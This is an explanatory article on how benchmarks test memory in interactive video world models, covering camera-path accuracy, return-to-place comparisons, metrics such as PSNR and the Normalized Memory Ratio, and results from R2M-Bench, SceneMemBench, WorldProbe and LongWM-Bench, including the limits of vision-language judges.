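### The right path through changing scenery

The last column of the table measures how much the scene deforms, which the camera's path can't show. *StrideWorld* starts from images with known depth, so the researchers know where points on the visible surfaces are in three dimensions. They use half of these points to recover the camera's pose, then check whether the other half appear where they should from that pose. They divide the error by the error for a rigid scene rendered along the same path, so a score of 1 means no measurable deformation.

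A model can move its camera correctly through a world that changes shape. HY-World 2.0 followed its commands best, but its scenes had four times the error of a rigid scene. H3-World's scenes had only 1.6 times the error of a rigid scene, though the model almost never reached the predicted endpoint. Across the 14 ranked models, the rankings for scene error and for combining actions were almost uncorrelated (−0.07).

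The fresh-room model could also replace objects, such as the green sofa, and still get perfect group-action scores by returning the camera to exactly the right position and direction. Deformation can affect the path scores too, because it shifts the recovered camera. When the researchers deformed rendered scenes about as much as the models did, the result of the test for whether a route ended within one stride changed for 5 to 12 of 60 routes.

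### Actions with no inverse

Even simple movements don't always form a group. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) gives walls and edible items as examples. If a robot drives into a wall, it stays where it is. Reversing 1 m should then leave it 1 m behind its starting point, so a correct model would fail the inverse test.

Other actions change the world permanently. Kwon and colleagues mention firing a gun, and Gu and colleagues mention bending an object. No command undoes either action, so these tests can't show whether a model retains the result.

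## Returning to a place already seen

Measuring the camera's path can't show whether a sofa has changed colour, so testers also compare pictures of the same place from before the camera leaves and after it returns.

### Leaving a place and coming back

In the basic test, the tester shows the model a place, moves the camera until the place is out of view, brings the camera back, and compares the new frame with the old one. In the courtyard house, the tester compares the first view of the north room with the view after the fourth door.

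Tests differ in whether the model's record of the trip is real footage or its own output. *SceneMemBench* (2026), which also includes returns from new angles, uses both. In one version, the model receives real footage of the trip so far and generates only the last part, which the tester compares with real frames. This tests whether the model can use a good record of the past. In the other, the model generates the whole trip from a single starting view, and the tester compares the return with that view. This is closer to what a user experiences, because the model's own errors can spoil the record before the return.

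To test memory, the trip has to outlast the frames the model can still access. Otherwise the model can copy the old view, and the test provides little evidence about longer trips. Testing only one return may also overstate a model's memory. *WorldMemBench* (2026), which tests nine models on 260 cases and also covers events that continue out of view, found that memory kept getting worse after the first return.

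### Five ways to compare two frames

The return frame will rarely match the original exactly, so the tester has to decide which differences matter. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, compare frames at several levels:

| Level | What the software compares | What it tolerates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Colour and brightness at each point | Almost nothing | Whether a difference comes from the scene or the camera |
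| Perceptual features | Patterns picked out by an image network | Slight changes in colour and texture | A small object that has changed |
| Place recognition | One summary of each whole image | Moderate changes of viewpoint and lighting | A different sofa in the same room |
| Objects | Each object found in the first frame, if it is still there | Objects in new positions | Rearranged furniture |
| Local geometry | Matching details, such as corners | Camera movement | Faults in the layout as a whole |

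A common pixel score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. If every value is off by 10, the PSNR is about 28 decibels, and if every value is off by 25, it is about 20. Small camera errors worsen pixel scores a lot. If the camera comes back a degree or two off, the dark stripes of a wallpaper may land where the light ones were, and the score will be poor even though the room is reproduced correctly.

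The geometry test allows for camera movement. Software matches details between the two frames, then looks for a pair of camera positions that could explain the matches. Because a detail in the first frame could be at any distance from the camera, these positions only narrow its location in the second frame to a line. Gu and colleagues count a match as correct if it falls within three pixels of that line. The test can miss changes in the layout because an object that has moved along its line still passes.

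They also ask a vision-language model to score each pair from 1 to 5 for whether it shows the same place in a compatible state. They tell it to ignore differences that the camera's movement could explain.

### Loops and triangles in Minecraft

*Toward Memory-Aided World Models* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces LoopNav, a set of recorded return trips in the game Minecraft. An automated player starts at a point A, turns a full circle to look around, walks to B and walks back. The distances are roughly 5, 15, 30 or 50 blocks. The recordings cover 147 locations, including 120 villages, and total 250 hours of video according to the conference listing, *LoopNav*. A model receives the outward trip and generates the return, which the researchers compare with the recorded one.

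In the original recordings, the game's route planner calculated the return route separately, so the player could come back by a slightly different path. Lian and colleagues later made the player retrace its outward route, and the two paths now differ by less than 0.05 blocks on average.

In the triangular task, the player walks from A to B to C, and the model generates the walk from C back to A. *WorldPack* (Oshima, Iwasawa and colleagues, 2025) describes the out-and-back task as memory retrieval, because the model has already seen the route. It describes the triangular task as spatial reasoning. No earlier frame shows the walk from C to A, so the model has to combine views from the other two sides into a layout and work out what the third looks like, much as a person does in a shortcut test.

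The player can only walk forwards, so even on the out-and-back trip it returns facing the other way and sees most things from a new side. On the triangular trip, the player may never have seen parts of the last side before. Lian and colleagues limit the distances so that it has seen most of that side, but a model still loses points for reasonable guesses about the rest.

The first four models failed both tasks. The table shows LPIPS, a perceptual measure of visual difference on which lower is better:

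| Model | Frames of history | Out and back, 5 blocks | Triangle, 5 blocks | Out and back, 50 blocks | Triangle, 50 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 32 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| MineWorld | 15 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| DIAMOND | 4 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Navigation World Model | 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

At 50 blocks, all four models scored better on the triangle task, which was supposed to be harder. These scores don't show that the triangle is easier, because they mainly reflect how well each model generates a Minecraft village. Even the shortest tasks typically involved 60 to 70 frames, and no model could take more than 32 as input, so most of the evidence was unavailable by the time the return began. Each score is also an average over only 18 videos.

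Lian and colleagues later added a score that ignores exact pixels. Software finds the houses, trees and other items in the real and generated frames, and pairs up items of the same type whose centres are within 10% of the image's diagonal. For each type,

score = 2p / (m + n)

where m and n are the numbers of items in the two frames and p is the number of pairs. If the real frame has three trees and the model draws two, both in the right place, the score is 4/5. The frame's overall score gives more weight to types that cover more of the image.

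This score stayed at a perfect 1.000 when the researchers shaved two pixels off the edges of objects or changed their colours, so a blue house could replace a red one without lowering the score. They have proposed separate scores for shape and texture to catch such changes.

### First-person and third-person returns

*MIND* (Ye, Lu et al., 2026) uses more varied scenes, such as forests, cities and interiors. Volunteers recorded 250 videos in a game engine, half from a first-person view and half from a camera that follows a character.

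One test gives the model part of a recording and the actions that followed, and measures the squared error between the frames it generates and the real ones. In another test, which has no real frames for comparison, the model moves or turns the camera along one of ten short paths and then reverses, and the researchers compare its frames from the way out with those from the way back. When the camera moves left and then right, it keeps facing the same way, so frames from the same position should match exactly.

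| Model | Error against recording, first-person | Error against recording, third-person | Mirrored-path error, first-person | Mirrored-path error, third-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND-World, no history | 0.1091 | 0.1066 | 0.0359 | 0.0327 |
| MIND-World, with history | 0.1035 | 0.1042 | 0.0309 | 0.0316 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, no history | 0.1188 | 0.1404 | 0.0306 | 0.0372 |

Giving MIND-World, the researchers' own model, some history cut its error against the recordings by 5% in first person and 2% in third person. The small gain isn't surprising, because the model attends to only 25 frames at a time, or about a second of video.

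In third-person tests, the model must also control the character. Matrix-Game 2.0 couldn't do this, and its camera passed through the character and eventually lost it. MIND-World could, but its character walked through buildings. Squared error over the whole frame combines these faults with mistakes about the place, so third-person scores measure memory less clearly.

### Why standing still scores well

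Matrix-Game 2.0 has the lowest average mirrored-path error in first person, but the average doesn't reflect two faults that Ye and colleagues found. When they told the model to move left and then right, it stayed where it was during the first half and ended up far to the right of its starting point. The places it revisited on this path had also clearly changed.

Raw similarity scores, like the reversal tests, favor videos in which the camera stays still. If the camera never leaves the north room, the model can score well without remembering it. Scores also tend to be higher when the camera moves only a little, because much of the original view stays in the frame.

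Comparing generated frames with real footage of the whole trip mostly prevents a model from scoring well by keeping the camera still, because a still view won't match the footage from other rooms. The replay test in *Learning to Retrieve* (2026), for example, scores each generated frame against the real frame from the same point on a recorded route. This comparison isn't possible for invented scenes, which have no real frames and are the scenes most users will explore.

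### Comparing a return with the rest of the video

R2M-Bench deals with stillness by using each video as its own standard. It combines 100 starting images with three routes, for 300 tests. One route goes out and back, another adds turns, and the third follows a closed loop. A typical video has about 481 frames. The software then collects three kinds of frame pair:

- *Return pairs* come from moments when the commanded camera is back at nearly the same position and direction. The two frames must be at least a fifth of the video apart.
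- *Gap-matched pairs* are about as far apart in time, to within 30%, but don't involve a return.
- *Short-range pairs* are only about two to nine frames apart.

Suppose the courtyard walk takes 60 seconds, with 15 in each room. The return pair is two frames of the north room, one from the start and one from the end. A gap-matched pair could be a frame of the north room at 10 seconds and a frame of the west room at 55 seconds. The gap-matched frames should look different, so if they look alike, the video probably hasn't changed much.

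For any measure of similarity, let s_return, s_gap and s_short be the average scores of the three kinds of pair. Gu and colleagues define MemoryGain as the advantage of a return over an ordinary gap of the same length:

MemoryGain = s_return − s_gap

MemoryGain comes in the units of whichever measure the tester uses, so decibels can't be averaged with object scores. The Normalized Memory Ratio (NMR) removes the units by dividing by the range between short-range and gap-matched similarity:

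NMR = (s_return − s_gap) / (s_short − s_gap + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An NMR of 0 means that the return looks no more familiar than any other frame after the same gap. An NMR of 1 means that it matches the original as well as frames a fraction of a second apart match each other.

Here are two invented models, scored on a similarity scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Return | Gap-matched | Short-range | MemoryGain | Range | NMR |
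|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, and partly remembers | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Barely moves | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The second model scores higher on raw similarity, 0.96 to the first model's 0.70. The first model does better on both of the new scores, because the second model's frames look alike whether or not the camera has returned.

NMR can exceed 1. Gu and colleagues also tested WonderWorld, which builds an explicit 3D scene and renders it, and it scored 1.51. When the camera returns to the same spot, WonderWorld can render an almost identical image, whereas neighbouring frames differ slightly because the camera is moving.

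### When the range is close to zero

The second model's NMR is sensitive to small measurement changes. If its return similarity rises from 0.96 to 0.98, a difference that could easily be noise, its MemoryGain is 0.03 and its NMR rises to 0.75, higher than the first model's. With an even smaller range, NMR can take almost any value.

Gu and colleagues protect against this in three ways. They discard any video whose range on a given measure is 10⁻⁸ or less. They average the gains and the ranges over the remaining videos before dividing. They also advise readers to check MemoryGain and the range before trusting a high NMR.

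Averaging the gains and ranges before dividing greatly reduces the influence of nearly still videos. Suppose one video has a gain of 0.30 and a range of 0.50, and another, nearly still, has a gain of 0.03 and a range of 0.01. Their separate ratios are 0.6 and 3, which average 1.8. Dividing the average gain by the average range gives 0.65, close to the first video's ratio.

The cut-off has much less effect. A range of 0.001 passes easily, though it is far too small to be useful. A completely frozen video has a range of zero, so it is left out of the average instead of scoring zero, and occasional freezing may not lower a model's score.

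NMR can also overstate memory when the camera moves too slowly. Suppose a model moves the camera a tenth of the commanded distance and returns it precisely, with a return similarity of 0.99, a gap-matched similarity of 0.95 and a short-range similarity of 0.99. Its NMR is 1, though most of the original view may never have left the frame. The low MemoryGain of 0.04 is a sign of this problem.

### What R2M-Bench found

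The seven video models differed greatly. In the table, raw rank is a model's average position among the seven when scored by plain similarity, and motion is the average distance image points move between frames.

| Model | Memory | NMR | Raw rank | Motion (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamX-World-Memo | Retrieved frames | 0.706 | 2.10 | 2.17 |
| HY-WorldPlay | Retrieved frames | 0.485 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
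| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Retrieved frames | 0.403 | 3.40 | 2.20 |
| Lyra-2 | Frames retrieved by 3D geometry | 0.310 | 3.27 | 2.03 |
| LingBot-World-2-Fast | Plain context | 0.141 | 5.37 | 2.48 |
| LingBot-World-Fast | Plain context | 0.100 | 6.10 | 2.70 |
| SANA-WM | Recurrent state | 0.016 | 6.47 | 1.31 |

HY-WorldPlay ranks first on raw similarity but moves less than half as much as DreamX-World-Memo, which overtakes it on NMR, a measure that corrects for movement. The DreamX team at Alibaba produced both the benchmark and its top-scoring model, but there is a good independent reason for the correction. DreamX-World-Memo also has the largest MemoryGain on 8 of 11 measures. Its lead is smaller on closed loops, where its scores fall sharply.

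Six raters judged the consistency, motion and camera control of 210 videos to test whether the scores match what people notice. NMR had a rank correlation of 0.547 with their consistency ratings (95% interval 0.45 to 0.63), where 1 would mean the same order. The raters often disagreed with one another (their agreement score was 0.339, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so no automatic score could have matched them very closely.

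Raw similarity did slightly better, at 0.594. Gu and colleagues explain that it partly benefits from slow videos, which are easier to match. Within each model's videos, raw similarity's correlation with motion averaged −0.207, compared with 0.072 for NMR. The correction therefore removes most of an already fairly weak link with motion.

Slow motion doesn't fully explain why raw similarity agrees better with people's ratings. After the researchers adjusted for the ratings of motion and camera control and for the route, the correlation with consistency was 0.221 for raw similarity and 0.106 for NMR. The intervals overlap, so this doesn't show that raw similarity is the better measure of consistency, but the human ratings don't show that NMR is better either. The reasons to prefer NMR are the logic of the comparison and its weaker link with motion.

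Blurring the videos raised both raw similarity and MemoryGain by about a fifth. Raw similarity on SSIM, which compares small patches of two images, rose from 0.452 to 0.550, and MemoryGain rose from 0.044 to 0.053. The test is therefore less reassuring than the small absolute change in MemoryGain suggests. NMR rose proportionally less, from 0.33 to 0.37.

All of these scores also assume that the camera moved as commanded. If it didn't, a "return" pair may show two different places, and a steering error will be counted as a memory error.

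### Comparing memory designs

The simplest way to improve a model's memory is to give it more past frames, but this slows generation. Compression fits more frames into the same space. WorldPack keeps 2 frames at full size, 4 at a quarter and 16 at a sixteenth, which together take the space of 4 full frames. Oshima and colleagues report that packing 22 frames this way adds 16% to the model's running time.

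Other systems retrieve old frames when they become relevant. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) describes one that selects frames by camera position and overlapping view. WorldPack uses a similar rule to decide which frames to keep at full size, giving each one the score

overlap − 0.2 × age

where overlap is the share of the current view that the old frame covers and age runs from 0 for the newest frame to 1 for the oldest. When the visitor gets back to the north room, an early frame of the sofa with an overlap of 0.9 scores 0.7, while a recent frame of the west room with an overlap of 0.1 scores about 0.1. The sofa frame wins despite its age.

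A system can also store 3D points or surfaces, either to draw the scene directly or to find relevant earlier frames. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it as the video continues.

In R2M-Bench, the four systems that retrieve frames took the top four places. Gu and colleagues note that this doesn't prove retrieval is the reason, because the models also differ in size, training data and how they generate video. Size doesn't explain the order, though, because the winner has 5 billion parameters and the two LingBot models have 14 billion.

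In *Echo-Memory*, King, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained the same video model on the same data for the same number of steps and changed little besides the memory. The first two scores below are PSNR, one for following a recorded route and one for returning after a 180° turn. For the third, the camera turns 45° away from a distinctive object in a new scene and comes back, and a vision-language model scores the match out of 100.

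| Memory | Recorded route | 180° return | Return in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 10.03 | 10.32 | 12.25 |
| 5 frames | 11.92 | 10.72 | 50.75 |
| 20 frames | 12.54 | 11.07 | 58.63 |
| Frames compressed over time | 9.88 | 9.53 | 43.25 |
| Frames compressed and weighted | 9.63 | 8.81 | 9.00 |
| Compact spatial summary | 13.60 | 10.04 | 6.00 |
| Recurrent, earlier hybrid | 12.69 | 12.23 | 34.75 |
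| Recurrent, block by block | 9.59 | 11.95 | 69.00 |

More frames helped on every test, and most of the improvement in new scenes came from the first five. The other designs are harder to rank because the spatial summary was best on recorded routes and worst in new scenes. A tester who looked only at recorded routes would have picked the wrong design for returning to a place already seen.

A design's general type explains little even here. The two recurrent models differ by 34 points in new scenes. A recurrent model came first in King and colleagues' test, but the only one in R2M-Bench came last. The model with the spatial summary scored higher in new scenes when the researchers hid the summary from it (15.50 instead of 6.00), so the lower score reflects how this model used the summary, not the value of spatial memory in general.

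*Learning to Retrieve* supports that reading. A retrained version of VMem, a system that finds old frames through stored 3D surfaces, scored about 64.7 on the same test in new scenes. The paper's own recurrent model, which learns when to look back and what to look for, scored 72.57.

King and colleagues used a single training dataset and acknowledge that another might change how the models rank. Their score for new scenes also has the stillness problem. It compares the final frames with the starting image, so a camera that ignored the command to turn would get a perfect score. The winning recurrent model followed recorded routes less accurately than the model with only one frame of memory, which could mean its camera moved too little. Comparing its returns with gap-matched pairs from the same videos would help show whether it remembered the object or simply kept it in view.

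## New viewpoints and long exploration

A model can pass many return tests by copying an old frame. When the visitor returns to the same spot in the north room and faces the same way, an earlier frame already contains the right picture, and the model only has to retrieve it.

Suppose the visitor instead looks at the north room from the south room, through the courtyard windows. No earlier frame shows the green sofa from there. The model has to draw the sofa smaller and at a new angle, with the correct wall behind it and the correct part hidden by the window frame. A model that does this reliably must encode some information about where things are, not just how they looked from one position.

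New views are harder to score fairly, though. In LoopNav's triangular task, for example, a model can lose points for reasonable guesses about parts of the scene it hasn't seen.

### Seen views and new views

*SceneMemBench* tests both kinds of view with 600 camera recordings, averaging 19.5 seconds, from 33 scenes built with the game engine Unreal. In 200 recordings, the camera stays in one place and returns to an earlier view by turning away and back or by turning a full circle. In the other 400, it looks all the way round, moves 18 to 28 metres, and turns to face part of the scene from its new position.

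The researchers gave six open models the same true footage of each trip, had them generate only the last few seconds, and compared the final frame with a true one. The table shows two of their six measures. Content similarity compares summaries of the two images from DINOv2, and 1 is a perfect match. Depth error compares the depths that Depth Anything 3 estimates for the two frames:

depth error = average of |d − s·d′| / d

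where d is the estimated depth in the true frame, d′ is the estimated depth in the generated frame, and s is a single scale that fits one to the other. For seen views, the researchers scored each generated frame twice, against the true frame where the trip should have ended and against a nearby frame that shared more detail with it.

| Model | Content: seen, best match | Content: seen, planned end | Content: new, planned end | Depth error: seen, best match | Depth error: seen, planned end | Depth error: new, planned end |
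|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Zing-World 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| SANA-WM | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

### When a steering error looks like forgetting

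HY-WorldPlay leads on five of the six measures for seen views when its output is compared with the best-matching true frame, but on none when it is compared with the true frame at the planned end. In one trip, it redrew a ruined archway with its steps and walls but stopped turning too soon, so the picture best matched a true frame 24° before the planned end. A test that uses only the planned end frame would count much of that error as forgetting.

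To correct for steering, the software searches within 30° of the planned end and picks the frame with the most matching detail, which isn't always the right one. Using the frame it picked raised Matrix-Game 3.5's depth error slightly, from 0.24 to 0.27, although the correction shouldn't hurt a model that steered well.

The researchers always score new views at the planned end, because generated content can differ too much from the true frame for reliable matching. HY-WorldPlay's scores on new views therefore probably reflect the same steering fault and understate what it retained. Its depth error at the planned end is almost the same for seen and new views.

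On average, the six models still did worse on new views. With the planned end as the reference for both, mean content similarity was 0.78 for seen views and 0.60 for new ones. But the model also receives more footage before a new view, 17 to 33 seconds including a long walk, compared with 3.5 to 8.5 seconds of turning on the spot before a seen view.

To check whether camera movement caused the drop, the researchers added 80 trips in which the camera travels and then returns to a view it has seen. Content similarity was 0.88, so movement alone doesn't explain the drop. But these trips may be easy because a camera that goes forward and then backs up can keep much of the scene in frame throughout.

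The size of the change in angle made little difference. In half of the new-view trips, the researchers recorded how far the line of sight to a chosen target had rotated. The six models' published scores for content similarity average 0.62 for rotations of about 45° and 0.60 for rotations of about 135°. This may be because any new angle is enough to rule out copying, or because the longer trip causes much of the drop, but the results don't show which.

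A similarity of 0.60 also doesn't mean that a model retained 60% of a scene, because streets in one town look alike and a guess in the right style scores fairly well. On a sample of 48 trips of all kinds, Matrix-Game 3.0 scored 0.83 with the full footage and 0.56 with only the last frame before it started generating.

### When the model generates the whole trip

Rankings change when models have to generate the whole trip from one image. *SceneMemBench* tests this with 60 cases. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compares the first view with the view on return and scores from 0 to 1 whether they show the same scene and whether the layout is consistent. The test also includes two closed systems, Genie 3 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster.

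| Model | Same scene, seen | Same scene, new | Layout, seen | Layout, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Happy Oyster | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SANA-WM | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
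| Zing-World 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Matrix-Game 3.5 had the lowest depth error on new views when it received true footage. In this test, it came fifth of the six open models for the layout of new views. Zing-World fell too, from third on the content of new views to last. The two tests use different scoring methods, which could explain some of the change. But in 25 handheld videos of real places, Matrix-Game 3.5 also scored only 0.05 for the layout of new views, compared with 0.83 for seen ones.

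The memory design of Matrix-Game 3.5 probably explains this. The model places patches of old frames at estimated 3D positions and projects them into each new view. With true footage, it stores good patches in roughly the right places, but when it generates the whole trip, it stores its own mistakes, which reappear in later views.

Scores also depended on the route. All six open models scored lower after turning a full circle than after turning away and retracing the turn. Matrix-Game 3.5's layout score was 0.89 after retracing and 0.17 after a full circle, and HY-WorldPlay's scores were 0.97 and 0.39. The courtyard walk is more like the full circle, since the visitor never retraces a step.

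Genie 3 has the highest average on every measure, though each average covers only 30 cases. Its lead over HY-WorldPlay on recognising the same scene could be due to chance. Its leads on layout are better supported, at 0.14 for both seen views (95% interval 0.03 to 0.24) and new views (0.01 to 0.27).

### Letting an agent steer

A fixed list of camera commands works badly in a world that the model invents as it goes, because "forward for ten seconds" may follow a corridor in one rollout and hit a wall in the next. *WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has an AI agent choose each move after seeing the latest frames. The agent pursues one of four kinds of goal: approaching a partly hidden object, following a road or corridor, viewing a scene from several sides, or exploring one new region after another. The 164 cases last up to 180 seconds each.

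The agent may take a different route each time, so the researchers look afterwards for places it returned to. A program called ViPE estimates the camera's path from the video. The software then selects up to five spots at least 3 metres apart. For each spot, it selects up to eight frames from within 3 metres and 30°, all at least eight seconds apart. A vision-language model compares the frames and scores their consistency from 0 to 10.

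This approach avoids most of the steering problem because it makes comparisons based on where the camera went, even if the camera didn't follow its commands. It still depends on ViPE's estimates, and it doesn't solve the stillness problem, because the selection rules don't require the camera to leave a spot between frames.

In the table, image quality is scored from 0 to 1. Content quality is scored from 0 to 10 and reflects whether objects and their arrangement look sensible in single frames. The "passed" column gives the share of rollouts that passed screening.

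| Model | Passed | Average length | Image quality | Content quality | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlayaWorld | 89.6% | 56.9 s | 0.560 | 6.14 | 6.53 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 62.2% | 49.5 s | 0.556 | 5.76 | 6.31 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 69.5% | 52.7 s | 0.583 | 7.55 | 5.92 |
| DreamX-World | 56.1% | 42.9 s | 0.458 | 7.36 | 5.87 |
| SANA-WM | 65.9% | 40.8 s | 0.474 | 6.91 | 5.62 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 81.1% | 59.6 s | 0.542 | 6.08 | 5.37 |
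| ABot-World | 65.9% | 51.3 s | 0.439 | 6.39 | 5.20 |
| WorldPlay (Wan version) | 57.9% | 42.4 s | 0.603 | 6.29 | 4.16 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 73.2% | 54.4 s | 0.565 | 6.09 | 4.01 |
| LingBot-World | 48.8% | 39.5 s | 0.532 | 6.61 | 3.78 |

Image quality and memory are almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.05 between the two columns. The Wan version of WorldPlay has the best images but the third-worst memory, while DreamX-World has the second-worst images but the fourth-best memory.

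Content quality can also decline even when image quality does not. Matrix-Game 3.0's image quality rose slightly during its rollouts, but its content quality fell by 0.051 points a second, or about 3 points over a minute. Newer models generally maintained both for longer than older ones.

All ten models tested by Wang and colleagues scored higher on texture than on layout. DreamX-World, for instance, scored 6.47 on texture and 5.07 on layout. These scores seem to conflict with the paper's description of models as often keeping the coarse layout of a place after a short absence while losing its texture. A model would produce this pattern of scores if it redrew a room with the right materials in the wrong arrangement. When the camera returned from a different direction, the models often drew an entirely different scene.

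### Rollouts that never reach the scorer

The memory scores leave out many rollouts. If a rollout was too short, the researchers tried again up to three times and kept the longest attempt. They then discarded rollouts that were still too short or had severe visual or camera faults. More than half of LingBot-World's rollouts failed these checks, compared with about a tenth of AlayaWorld's.

This screening probably inflates the weaker models' scores. The agent gives up when it keeps losing track of its target, which can happen because the model made the target disappear. Counting every discarded rollout as zero would be too harsh, since the tracker or the agent may be at fault, but it shows how much the screening can affect the ranking. AlayaWorld would stay first, HY-WorldPlay would rise from sixth to second, and Matrix-Game 3.0 would fall from second to fourth.

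The 180-second limit can also be misleading, because every model averaged less than 60 seconds and only 8.5% to 26.8% of rollouts lasted longer than 60 seconds. The detailed image and content scores come from 327 of more than 1,600 rollouts.

### Returns after one to three minutes

*LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires long trips. Its 300 tasks last 60 to 180 seconds each and use fixed commands, and half of them include planned returns. Some routes retrace their path, some form loops, and some visit several places in turn and then return to each.

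The main memory score compares each return with the first view of the same place and gives later returns more weight:

score = Σₖ (tₖ − t₀) · s(z₀, zₖ) / Σₖ (tₖ − t₀)

Here t₀ is the time of the first view, tₖ is the time of return k, and s(z₀, zₖ) is the similarity between the DINOv2 features of the two views. Suppose the visitor returns to the north room 60 and 120 seconds after the first view, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5. The score is (60 × 0.8 + 120 × 0.5) / 180, or 0.60. The published scores are this value multiplied by 100.

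Another score compares each return with the visit before it. If the green sofa is teal on the first return and blue on the second, the second return looks more like the first return than like the original. The two scores together can reveal this kind of drift.

| Model | Subject appearance | Return against first view | Return against previous return | Correct turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra 2.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 86.8 | 95.9% |
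| Cosmos 3 | 82.2 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 23.6% |
| Alaya-EVOKE | 78.0 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 42.7% |
| DreamX-World | 77.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 90.3% |
| Happy Oyster | 76.8 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 93.3% |
| Echo-WM | 78.9 | 56.8 | 62.6 | 92.9% |
| Yume 1.5 | 79.0 | 47.9 | 58.4 | 24.4% |
| LingBot-World v2 | 76.3 | 46.4 | 52.7 | 88.2% |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 78.1 | 39.4 | 51.0 | 95.6% |
| ABot-World | 76.6 | 34.6 | 41.3 | 81.7% |
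| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 79.4 | 24.8 | 34.7 | 90.2% |
| Genie 3 | 76.7 | – | – | – |

Subject appearance measures how stable the main subject looks from frame to frame and against the opening frame. Lyra 2.0 and Matrix-Game 2.0 score equally on this measure, but when the camera returns to the starting view, Lyra's image resembles the original far more closely (79.8 against 24.8). Appearance scores for all 12 models fall within 6 points of one another, while return scores, available for 11 of them, span 55 points. A model's appearance score is therefore almost no guide to what it retains.

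For comparison, pairs of frames from similar camera positions in 50 handheld videos of real places scored 85.3. Lyra's 79.8 looks respectable next to that, although the real-video score comes from other scenes and only two views per place.

Cosmos 3 scored 79.3, but it followed fewer than a quarter of its commands to turn, partly because its interface can't tilt the camera. Its views may therefore match largely because the camera never properly left the starting view. To rule out such cases, Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring for four other models, using only pairs of views where the camera had clearly gone away and come roughly back. The order of the four stayed the same, which supports the contrast between Lyra and Matrix-Game 2.0.

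Steering errors can also lower these scores. A turn counts as correct if it goes at least 4° in the right direction, no matter how large it should have been, so a model could be marked correct on every turn and still end up facing the wrong wall. Even with a check that allowed the camera to be up to 60° off, only 82 pairs of views, from 51 of the 150 return tasks, passed for all four models.

Steering may be one reason why Matrix-Game 3.0 came second for memory in *WorldProbe* but ninth of eleven in *LongWM-Bench*. Screening and trip length may also contribute, since *WorldProbe* discarded 38% of its rollouts and its average trip was shorter than the shortest task in *LongWM-Bench*.

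### Vision-language models as judges

*SceneMemBench*'s whole-trip scores and *WorldProbe*'s memory scores both come from vision-language models, which are least reliable on new views, the most interesting part of the test. Two people compared 240 pairs of whole-trip results from *SceneMemBench* and chose the better result in each pair or declared a tie. Their choices on layout matched Gemini's scores for 83% of pairs with seen views and 69% of pairs with new views. Agreement was only 62% when the camera had moved forward and looked back. The two people also found these pairs hard, and couldn't judge the layout in 7 of the 60. Genie 3's lowest layout score, 0.30, comes from this kind of trip, so it deserves little weight.

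*RoboWorM* (2026), which evaluates video models for robots, also found that vision-language judges struggle to tell whether several views agree. In *WorldProbe*, Wang and colleagues gave the agent a separate tracker and depth estimator because current models have limited spatial reasoning, but they used the same general type of model to score layout.

AI judges are better at ranking models than at scoring them. In *WMEval* (2026), three people and an AI judge rated how well videos matched the scene described in a prompt. The human and AI rankings had a correlation of 0.90, but the AI judge gave weak models much higher scores than people did. It gave HY-WorldPlay 0.78, while people gave it 0.52. Both gave the reference simulation about 0.91. In *MindView* (2026), which tests image generators on new views of a scene, the AI judge's scores for spatial accuracy were 8 to 13 points out of 100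 lower than people's.

In *GeoFlip Preview* (2026), a GPT model and a Claude Opus model rated the same videos for structural faults. The two judges ranked the 16 video models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, but their scores differed by an average of 15 points out of 100.

These results are a reason for caution about *WorldProbe*'s conclusion that long-range memory is weak, because that conclusion depends on the absolute scores. Seven of the ten models scored above 5 for memory, and a stricter or more lenient judge could shift all the scores. Scoring real footage with the same judge would show what score a consistent world gets. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable.

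### Depth estimates as a stand-in for geometry

Depth Anything 3 estimates depth from a single picture, based on its training on other pictures, without measuring the room. A study and a bedroom of the same size, each seen from the door, might produce similar depths, so a low depth error shows that two frames have a similar shape, but not that they show the same place. *SceneMemBench* calls the measure a proxy. In 120 comparisons, depth error agreed with people's judgements of geometry 75% of the time, while DINOv2 agreed with their judgements of content 87.5% of the time.

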